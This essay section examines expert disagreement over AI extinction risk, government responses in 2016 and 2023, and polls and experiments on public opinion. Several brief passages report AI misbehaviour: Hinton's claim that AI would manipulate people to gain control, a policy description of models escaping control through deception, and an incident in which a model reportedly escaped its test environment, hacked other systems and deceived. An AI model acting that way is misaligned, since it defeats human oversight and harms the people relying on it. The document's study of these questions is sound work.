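### Which laureate to believe

In 2015 a newspaper reader could ignore the celebrities and believe the AI researchers. By the end of 2023 this no longer worked, because leading researchers disagreed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio thought extinction was a serious risk, while LeCun, as Heaven reported, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

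The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote about this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He suggested that a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments can still look at five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert argues, and especially how well they answer the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, as shown by degrees and prizes, for example
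- their interests and biases
- their track records

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, so that prize doesn't help decide who is right about AI risk. Hinton's later Nobel Prize doesn't settle the dispute either, since LeCun is also an expert on neural networks.

Goldman pointed out that a second expert's agreement adds little if that expert simply follows the first. At least fifteen people on the Center for AI Safety's page had posts at the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught for decades. Some of them may have reached their views independently, and a few worked in other fields, but their agreement is weaker evidence than fifteen independent judgments would be. Surveys of the whole field avoid some of this problem, and they show that the typical researcher's view is somewhere between Hinton's and LeCun's.

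The three men's interests give slightly more reason to trust Hinton and Bengio than LeCun. LeCun worked for Meta, which was fighting restrictions on open models. Bengio was at a university, and Hinton had retired but still had a stake in the AI company Cohere. However, LeCun held his opinion before Meta had open models, so his job does not explain it well.

Even people who follow the subject closely find it difficult to judge how well the experts argue. Von Wendt thought that Bengio and Tegmark clearly had the stronger arguments in Toronto. A commenter under the same post reported moving towards Bengio's position, but thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. A layperson can still judge some of LeCun's premises without expert help. His claim that people won't build dangerous machines has little to do with neural networks, and anyone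 who knows some industrial history can think of cases on both sides. LeCun cited the nuclear-powered car, which nobody put into production, but oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors had warned that it was poisonous.

Goldman thought track records were especially useful because laypeople can often check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The track records in this dispute are mixed. Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists, and Ng underestimated how capable deep neural networks would become. So far, people who expected AI to improve quickly have been more accurate than people who didn't. But nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward.

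Another approach is to give each expert some weight instead of choosing between them. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent, while LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million. Suppose a reader trusts LeCun nine times as much as Tegmark, and takes Tegmark's figure as exactly 10 percent:

0.9 × 0.00000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

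The result is about 1 percent, almost all of it from Tegmark's estimate. A reader would have to be nearly certain that Tegmark was wrong to get anywhere near LeCun's figure. This is the best reason for a layperson to take the risk seriously without deciding who is right. But with this method, one confident, alarmist professor could make any danger look large. It works only if the higher figure deserves some trust, and nobody had measured either the 10 percent or the one in 100 million.

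### Trespassing in both directions

All of this assumes that the laureates are experts on the question. They are experts on neural networks, but extinction also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave. Hinton may have been trespassing in 2023, by Ballantyne's definition, as Hawking was in 2014, although Hinton's field is closer to the question.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable only where the environment is regular and people can learn from their mistakes. A researcher who trains neural networks finds out fairly quickly whether an idea works, but nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting what superhuman machines would do to a society. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed largely because it depended on how hospitals work as well as on neural networks.

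The best reply is that part of the warning is about the technology itself. Hinton and Bengio said that AI was improving faster than they had expected, and that nobody knew how to make sure a system more intelligent than people would do what people want. They were among the people best qualified to judge those points, and didn't need to be experts on AI's social effects to do so. No other profession is better qualified to judge the social effects either, because nobody has studied a society that contains superhuman machines.

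This reply supports the one-sentence statement better than it supports Hinton's forecasts. Anyone who thinks extinction is possible, and that nobody knows how to rule it out, has enough reason to call the risk a priority. Estimating how likely extinction is also requires a view of how people will respond.

LeCun's reassurance has the same problem. His view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence is within his field, but his view that people would stop building a dangerous AI is a forecast about business and politics. The chief executives who signed the statement are evidence against that forecast if they meant what they signed, because they went on building machines they thought could cause extinction. If they didn't mean it, the critics were right about their motives, and the case for worry has to rest on the professors.

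Citation counts can't settle this dispute, although organisers keep using them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. Both men signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, and the center's newsletter said the signatories included "the two most cited scientists of all time". A high citation count is good evidence that a person's research has influenced other researchers, and it refutes any claim that the person doesn't work on AI. But it also depends on the size of the field. Researchers now publish huge numbers of papers that use deep learning, and many cite its founders.

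Citing a researcher also doesn't imply agreement with their views about the future. Most people who cite Hinton are using his methods and may never have thought about extinction. "Deep learning", a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, is one of the most cited papers in the field, and each new citation adds one to the total of all three.

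## How governments responded in 2016 and in 2023

On 12 October 2016, almost two years after Hawking's BBC interview, the White House and a House of Commons committee each published a report on AI. Both reports mentioned superintelligence, but neither recommended doing much about it. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The public warnings that Hinton and Bengio began earlier that year may have contributed to this change, but the heads of AI companies had also been talking to ministers, and anyone in government could now use ChatGPT.

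### The White House report of 2016

Officials from across the federal government wrote the American report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They described how intelligent machines might design better machines until people lost control of them, leaving humans "extinct at worst". They called this an old science fiction story that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to, and contrasted it with a more positive view "held by many researchers", in which machines work as safe assistants and teammates.

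This is the outsider objection in polite official language. It contrasts industry leaders (presumably Musk and Gates) with researchers, which doesn't account for Stuart Russell, a researcher who shared the fear.

The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Their main reason was that a government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not it believed the fears. It should tackle existing problems with privacy, security and safety, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. The open letter of January 2015 had asked for little more than that. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's credentials, but it works only while the danger is distant. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years might also want to test or restrict the most powerful systems.

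The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. The officials also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Few of that half can have thought it very unlikely by 2036. The officials called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", which was fair because a review they cited had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Where they discussed the survey, they gave its predicted dates but not its estimates of how likely a catastrophe was.

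They did want early warning. The White House had held five public workshops and received 161 written comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) covered the ones about safety. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on AI extinction risk.) Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of sign that human-level AI was getting closer:

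- one system handles many loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it could do all the housework
- one method replaces several separate ones
- a system transfers what it has learned, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish can also translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry

By the spring of 2023, chatbots could do everything in the last example, and the same kind of neural network was behind most of the progress in language. The housework robot still did not exist. Officials who had relied on this list would have had reason to reconsider even without hearing from Hinton.

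### Hawking in Parliament

In the introduction to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" as saying that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The quotation follows the wording of the Huffington Post version of the 2014 article. Russell and the other co-authors appear only in a footnote, which misdates the article by two months.

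The committee said it took up the subject because the government couldn't produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, so Hawking's warning doesn't seem to have caused the inquiry. The warning also had little effect on the conclusions, which concern checking that systems work as intended, explaining their decisions, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. The MPs thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would also advise on any limits that AI's progress might need.

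Existential risk researchers may have influenced that recommendation. The Future of Life Institute, two university centres and a related project had jointly proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s. But Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had also proposed something similar.

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee was more dismissive. Its summary, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, described many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". The peers had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The think tank disagreed and cited Hawking, who had died the month before. An article from inside the committee, SCL's *AI*, opened with Musk's comparison to nuclear weapons and Hawking's line about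 the end of the human race, then presented the views of two optimists. The celebrities' warnings were part of the background to the inquiry, but the committee didn't adopt their view.

The European Parliament came closest to adopting the warning. In May 2016, a draft report on robotics law warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people didn't prepare, might threaten "the survival of the species". The resolution that members passed in February 2017 said AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term" but omitted the clause about survival.

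### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos compiled a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on government documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos argued that the wrong people had shaped policy. These were "expanding experts" such as Hawking and Musk, who are undeniably experts in their own fields but whose knowledge of AI is questionable, a concept close to Ballantyne's epistemic trespassing. Galanos concluded that AI experts were largely absent from the debates and that governments should include them in making policy.

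The documents partly support the first claim, about influence. British MPs quoted Hawking and moved on, while American officials felt obliged to answer the "industry leaders" but mentioned the fear only to set it aside. The famous warners influenced what officials discussed but had little visible effect on the officials' recommendations. A chronology can't settle the claim, because it shows that a warning came before a document, but not what officials would have written without the warning.

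The second claim, that experts were absent, is wrong about the Commons inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists Stephen Muggleton, speaking for the main American association for AI research, among the witnesses on 24 May. On 28 June the committee heard from Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford. The MPs also visited DeepMind. In Washington, the computer scientist Ed Felten co-chaired the subcommittee behind the White House report. The claim is more plausible if "these debates" means the ones in newspapers.

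*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos's thesis, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. Its lay summary makes the milder claim that "not so many" specialists had joined the public debates that shaped policy. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos extended the account to Hinton. Neural network researchers had once avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic hopes. They began using it again as their method succeeded, and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, could now speak for AI as a whole.

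### From laughter to Bletchley Park

On 30 March 2023 a reporter at the White House quoted the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that without an indefinite halt to AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". People laughed, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, joked about the reporter's delivery before giving a general answer about the administration's work on AI.

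Two months later she had to respond to the Center for AI Safety's statement, and this time she was sober. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to be addressed first, but she didn't say whether President Biden feared extinction.

GPT-4 was already out on both occasions, so its release can't explain the contrast. The change of messenger might, but the claims differed too. Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die, while the statement only called the risk a priority. Jean-Pierre's answer also closely followed a White House fact sheet of 4 May, the day that Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tone had changed by the end of May, but officials had written the line almost four weeks before the statement, so the statement can't have produced it.

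Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, moved faster. His government published its plan for AI regulation on 29 March, as news of the pause letter broke. The government proposed no new regulator and asked existing ones to apply general principles. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and his office said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". After the extinction statement, he told the public that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and on 7 June he announced a global summit on AI safety.

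Richard Blumenthal chaired two US Senate hearings in 2023 that show how the conversation changed. On 16 May he read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. On 25 July his witnesses were Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Bengio said that he and many colleagues had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it could take between a few years and a few decades. He wanted governments to limit who could access powerful systems and what those systems could do. Russell proposed a regulator that could take systems off the market for crossing certain lines, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

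Amodei, the company head among the witnesses, warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, the most specific and immediate danger anyone described that day. In September, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models. Bengio and Russell supported strict oversight, but in May Altman had already asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal never became law.

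European and British leaders then began to use the scientists' words. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). She attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts, and proposed a global panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science. On 26 October, Sunak read out the whole sentence and credited it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely case people could lose control of AI completely, but that some experts thought this would never happen and nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

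The summit, held at Bletchley Park, covered criminals and biological weapons as well as existential threats, according to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI*. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It doesn't mention extinction or require any specific action. Still, officials had gone from advising that such concerns should have little effect on policy to naming loss of control in an international agreement.

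The summit also commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. On the second evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage.

### What the scientists can take credit for

| Text or decision in 2023 | People whom officials met or quoted | Link to the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet, 4 May | Heads of four companies | None in the text |
| Sunak's office on "existential threats", 24 May | Heads of three companies | None in the text |
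| Von der Leyen's proposal for a global panel, September | Signatories of the May statement | Quoted as a reason |
| Sunak's AI Safety Institute, October | Signatories of the May statement | Quoted as a reason |
| Biden's executive order on AI, October | None in the text | None in the text |
| International report on AI safety, November | Bengio, as its chair | Direct |

Bengio's report is the clearest case of scientific standing affecting how governments responded. Governments wanted an authoritative account of the evidence and put a deep learning pioneer in charge of it. They would have been very unlikely to offer Musk that job. Von der Leyen and Sunak both cited the May statement as a reason for acting, but this doesn't show that it persuaded them, because leaders who have already decided to act will look for the most impressive people to quote. Executives had also signed the statement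 alongside professors, so any influence it had can't be credited to scientists alone.

The timing is some evidence against the simplest alternative, that chatbots alone changed officials' minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available when Sunak's government published its relaxed plan in March, and the products hadn't changed much by late May. Hinton resigned in between, but several meetings with company heads also took place in that period. Sunak's office first mentioned existential threats after one of those meetings, six days before the statement. Hinton may have prompted the question, since his warnings had been in the news for three weeks, but the text doesn't show that he did. He said in early May that the White House had asked for his advice, but there is no public record of what it did with the advice.

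Some people in government already held these views. The British government wrote in its national AI strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run its new taskforce on advanced AI. That April, before Hinton left Google, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The ministers who appointed him probably shared some of his concern, but the appointment doesn't show who persuaded them.

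Sunak also wanted Britain to lead, and said he hoped to make it the home of AI safety regulation. *New National Purpose*, a plan for British leadership in AI from former prime minister Tony Blair's think tank, urged the government to multiply its planned computing capacity by ten. A safety summit suited that ambition, regardless of who had warned about AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, conclude that Britain became a global leader in coordinating safety work, more willing to address the risks than the United States and less cautious than the EU. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so they are sympathetic observers.

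The American evidence is weaker. Biden's order of 30 October required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and its description of dangerous models includes ones that could escape human control through deception. The order doesn't mention Hinton or Bengio. Bruce Reed, the White House official who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that the film had given him more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

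Bareis and colleagues think talk of existential risk has influenced policy too much and drawn attention away from present harms. Besides von der Leyen's speech, they point to Bengio's role in 2024 in writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and to a California safety bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. These links are documented, but California's governor vetoed the bill, and the European Commission had proposed the law behind the code in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings.

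### Parliament after the summit

In the autumn of 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into language models, with evidence from witnesses including Hogarth and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), criticised Sunak's government for taking too narrow a view of AI safety. According to SCL, the peers wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and saw a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* noted that the summit had drawn similar complaints. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness saw no strong existential risk from language models.

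The same peers gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood", though not within three years. This went slightly further than a different Lords committee, which had called the real risks mundane in 2018. In the debate on the report, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, one member called the three-year timeframe "not very reassuring" and described a conversation with Hinton, mentioning his Nobel Prize and departure from Google.

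Politicians have kept citing such credentials. In a January 2026 Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker argued that people would be "mad to ignore" warnings from winners of Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. The speaker then named Altman before Hinton, followed by Musk and Wozniak. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, a former Defence Secretary compared superintelligence to nuclear war and cited leading AI scientists and "even the CEOs", apparently considering the executives' warnings more surprising.

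Lord Fairfax opened the January debate by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, according to the House of Lords Library. He asked this in light of a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about systems that "may evade human oversight and control". His question didn't name the celebrities or the scientists who had warned about AI.

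## Did the messenger change public opinion? Claims, polls and experiments

Most people encountered both waves of warnings as headlines. In American polls, worry about extinction didn't rise after May 2023, when Hinton and hundreds of other researchers spoke up. It should have risen if the public trusted scientists more than celebrities on this subject. American worry had clearly increased earlier, between 2015 and January 2023. British worry jumped in mid-2023, but that jump has several possible causes. Almost nobody has run an experiment that could isolate the messenger's effect.

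### How far the claims differed

Comparing messengers is only fair if they made roughly the same claim.

| | Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | Gates, January 2015 | Hinton's interviews, May 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm happens | Machines keep improving their own design until people can't control them | Not explained | AI that sets its own subgoals seeks control, and manipulates people to get it | Not explained |
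| When | No date | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | No date |
| Stated confidence | No law of physics rules it out; no probability | "Concerned"; no probability | Little confidence in the dates; 50 percent when pressed, as an admission of ignorance | No probability |
| Request | Take it seriously and do more research | None | About as much effort on control as on making AI more powerful | Make it a global priority |

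Hawking, Gates and Hinton all worried about machines more intelligent than people. Nobody in the table gave a calculated probability. The one-sentence statement of 2023 explained less than the 2014 article, so a fuller argument wasn't the reason the scientists succeeded.

The timescale of the warnings changed most. Gates put the danger decades away, while Hinton thought AI might overtake people within five years. Someone who dismissed Gates's warning but worried about Hinton's may have been responding to the date rather than the speaker. The warnings also asked for more, at first for further research and later for AI risk to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even if public worry had risen sharply after May 2023, these changes might have caused part of the rise.

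### Attention on Twitter, in newspapers and in searches

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied how Twitter users talked about AI between 2007 and 2018. They drew on the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that the people and media passing on news of a danger can make the public see it as larger or smaller. They looked for when users began to associate AI with risk in significant numbers, and what kind of risk those users had in mind. They found that it was mostly existential risk, which became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Musk made his remark about the demon that October, and Hawking gave his BBC interview in December.

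No AI disaster had happened to explain the change, and Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements had driven it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite their study as evidence that this fear may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents. But critics had said that the best-known figures of the first wave were not experts. On Twitter, people without a background in AI research were apparently able to put extinction on the agenda.

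The timing supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that they would need a network analysis to reconstruct how the idea spread between accounts. Bostrom's book and the film *Transcendence* also came out in 2014. A post that links AI with extinction may also be mocking the link.

Nerlich narrowed her search of the English-language press to British newspapers and found about 200 articles published from 2007 to June 2023. The first appeared during a period of excitement about nanotechnology and featured the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who then dropped out of her collection. In 2012 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. From 2015 Musk appeared more often, alongside Rees and Bostrom. Nerlich describes Hinton as a "new player" in 2023.

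For about a decade, British readers mostly heard about this risk from an astronomer, a philosopher and an entrepreneur. Nerlich doesn't count how often each name appears, so her account is an informed reader's impression of 200 articles. By June 2023 Rees, the astronomer, took a milder view than Hinton. He wrote that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but wouldn't bring the death of humanity.

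Newspaper coverage doesn't necessarily make readers curious. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People curious about Hinton's warning could have searched for something else, but the contrast between the two kinds of story is striking.

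### Polls that repeat a question

Comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI is rare, according to Our World in Data. One of the few series that reaches back to the first wave comes from the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023). It asked Americans by telephone in April 2015 and late January 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

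| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Very or somewhat worried | 44% | 55% |
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |
| Thought AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| People polled | 1,005 | 805 |

The second poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so worry probably did increase, though perhaps by much less or more than 11 points. The scientists' campaign of 2023 can't have caused the increase, because the second poll ended two months before the pause letter and three months before Hinton resigned. The polls also don't measure the effect of the first wave of warnings, since Hawking, Musk and Gates had all given theirs before the first poll.

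ChatGPT had been out for two months in January 2023, and 60 percent of those polled had heard of such programs. It is a plausible cause of the change in fear of extinction, but people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Views on jobs and quality of life had hardly changed since 2015, so fear of extinction changed more over those eight years than opinions about AI in general.

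For the months around Hinton's resignation, the best evidence comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, five days after news of the pause letter broke. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same thing that November. The known readings are:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened since the previous reading |
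|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | Hinton's Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | The superintelligence statement of October 2025 |

Between April and November 2023, when the best-known scientists gave their warnings, concern fell by three points, and the share who weren't concerned at all rose from 17 to 23 percent. The lowest figure for concern, which MarketingProfs reported, came a few weeks after Hinton won the Nobel Prize. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found that it had almost returned to its level of three years earlier.

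These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientists persuaded a large part of the American public, but they don't show that the scientists had no effect. Without them, worry might have fallen further as chatbots became familiar, and we can't observe what Americans would have thought if Hinton had stayed at Google. The series also begins just after the pause letter, so the first reading already includes any immediate effect of that letter. Most of the later polls had only about 1,100 respondents, which makes changes of three or four points unreliable.

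### What people mean by "concerned"

Critics objected that the first April poll had primed people, because an earlier question mentioned the pause letter and its "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll a week later. This time it first asked about the end of humanity in general, let people answer that AI couldn't possibly cause it, and listed AI alongside eight other threats. The result for AI was the same, 46 percent.

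In the same poll, two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Just over half were concerned about each of pandemics and climate change, and a quarter about an alien invasion. When the pollsters named no cause, only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI. These answers are inconsistent, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, and they suggest that naming a threat is enough to raise worry about it.

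The age breakdowns also suggest that such answers are fragile. In Monmouth's poll, older people were more worried, with 61 percent of those 55 and over worried, against 46 percent of those under 35. In YouGov's second April poll, younger people were more concerned, with 60 percent of adults under 30 concerned, against 30 percent of those 65 and over. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used an online panel that people choose to join, and the questions differed slightly. Either difference could matter. But small changes in the total don't deserve much weight when two reputable polls taken ten weeks apart show opposite patterns by age.

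Different wording can also produce a much larger majority. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and 70 percent did (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed. Agreeing that governments should work on a danger is easier than saying that it worries you, and the statement's wording makes agreement more likely.

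The Americans who rejected the statement mostly objected to its content. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Next came disbelief that AI would cause extinction, which 23 percent of those who disagreed mentioned, and then the view that AI wasn't a threat yet. A more credible messenger might have persuaded some people who doubted the extinction risk, but would do little to sway those who care more about other problems.

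Extinction from AI is a minor worry even for many people who say it concerns them. In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov found that 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63 percent were very concerned about fake video and audio. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

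The best evidence that opinion changed in 2023 comes from Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports polls in which Britons chose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent just after the extinction statement. AI was the only cause chosen more often than in 2022, and the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime hadn't increased, so a general rise in pessimism can't explain the change.

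The 15 months between the last two polls included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, as well as the statement, so the polls can't isolate the statement's effect. YouGov also asked whether the government should have contingency plans for threats from AI. Support rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2022 and 64 percent in 2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT, when no deep learning pioneer was leading a public campaign.

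A broader measure of American opinion shifted at about the same time. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that around four in ten adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021 and 2022, and about half in 2023. The figure was 51 percent in 2024, but only 15 percent among the AI experts they surveyed. If ordinary people had taken their opinions from the typical expert, they would have been much less concerned. They may have listened to the worried experts, or worried about their jobs without listening to any experts.

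### Experiments that change the source

The cleanest test would give everyone the same warning about extinction, attribute it to Hawking for half of them and to Hinton for the other half, and compare their answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though it would be cheap to run. Field gave AI experts passages by different writers, but both the texts and the names varied.

The closest match in design is about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four of the groups read a short message, either about how AI saves energy or about how much it consumes, and attributed either to a scientist or to a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. Compared with the group that read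 nothing, the average ratings changed by:

| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The messenger made almost no difference, although the content of the message had a large effect. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that result could easily have arisen by chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four messengers of varying knowledge and trustworthiness did about equally well.

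This result counts against a large messenger effect, but the journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority. The two messengers also differed far less in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did in 1951. Claims about energy use are easier to believe than claims about extinction, and people may pay more attention to who is speaking when a claim is hard to believe.

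On the pause, YouGov ran a small test of its own within the second April poll. It randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

- With no source or argument, 57 percent supported a pause and 22 percent opposed it.
- When the question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and quoted their fears, 61 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it.
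- When the question added what critics of the letter said, 60 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it.

With about 330 people per version, chance alone could produce a difference of four points. The second version also added both an argument and a source, and the source was "technology leaders", not scientists. In the big poll the week before, which used the same wording as the second version, 69 percent supported a pause. The choice of sample and the surrounding questions apparently mattered at least as much as the mention of the 1,000 leaders.

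Consultants who test political messages have tried naming the warners. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal focus groups turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The July version of the script argued people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

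For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The consultants judged that this version worked much better, but they had also changed other parts of the script and they report no numbers, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it qualifies Neri and Cozman's finding. In 2014 there was no incident to describe, so a warning had little support beyond the argument and the person making it.

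Other experiments test messages without a messenger. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, though their result does not favour campaigns about extinction.

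In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its present effects on society, and some described its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe didn't make them care less about the immediate harms. This is evidence against one version of the objection that Narayanan and Gebru raised to the pause letter, but it doesn't settle whether politicians get distracted.

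### Arguments without a famous name

In 2016 Scott Alexander tested whether essays alone could persuade people, an experiment he describes in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. More than 3,000 of his readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names, and only about 10 percent of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs.

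Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Together, the four AI essays raised concern significantly more than the control did, but the differences among them weren't significant. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. So an argument can persuade people a little without a credited author.

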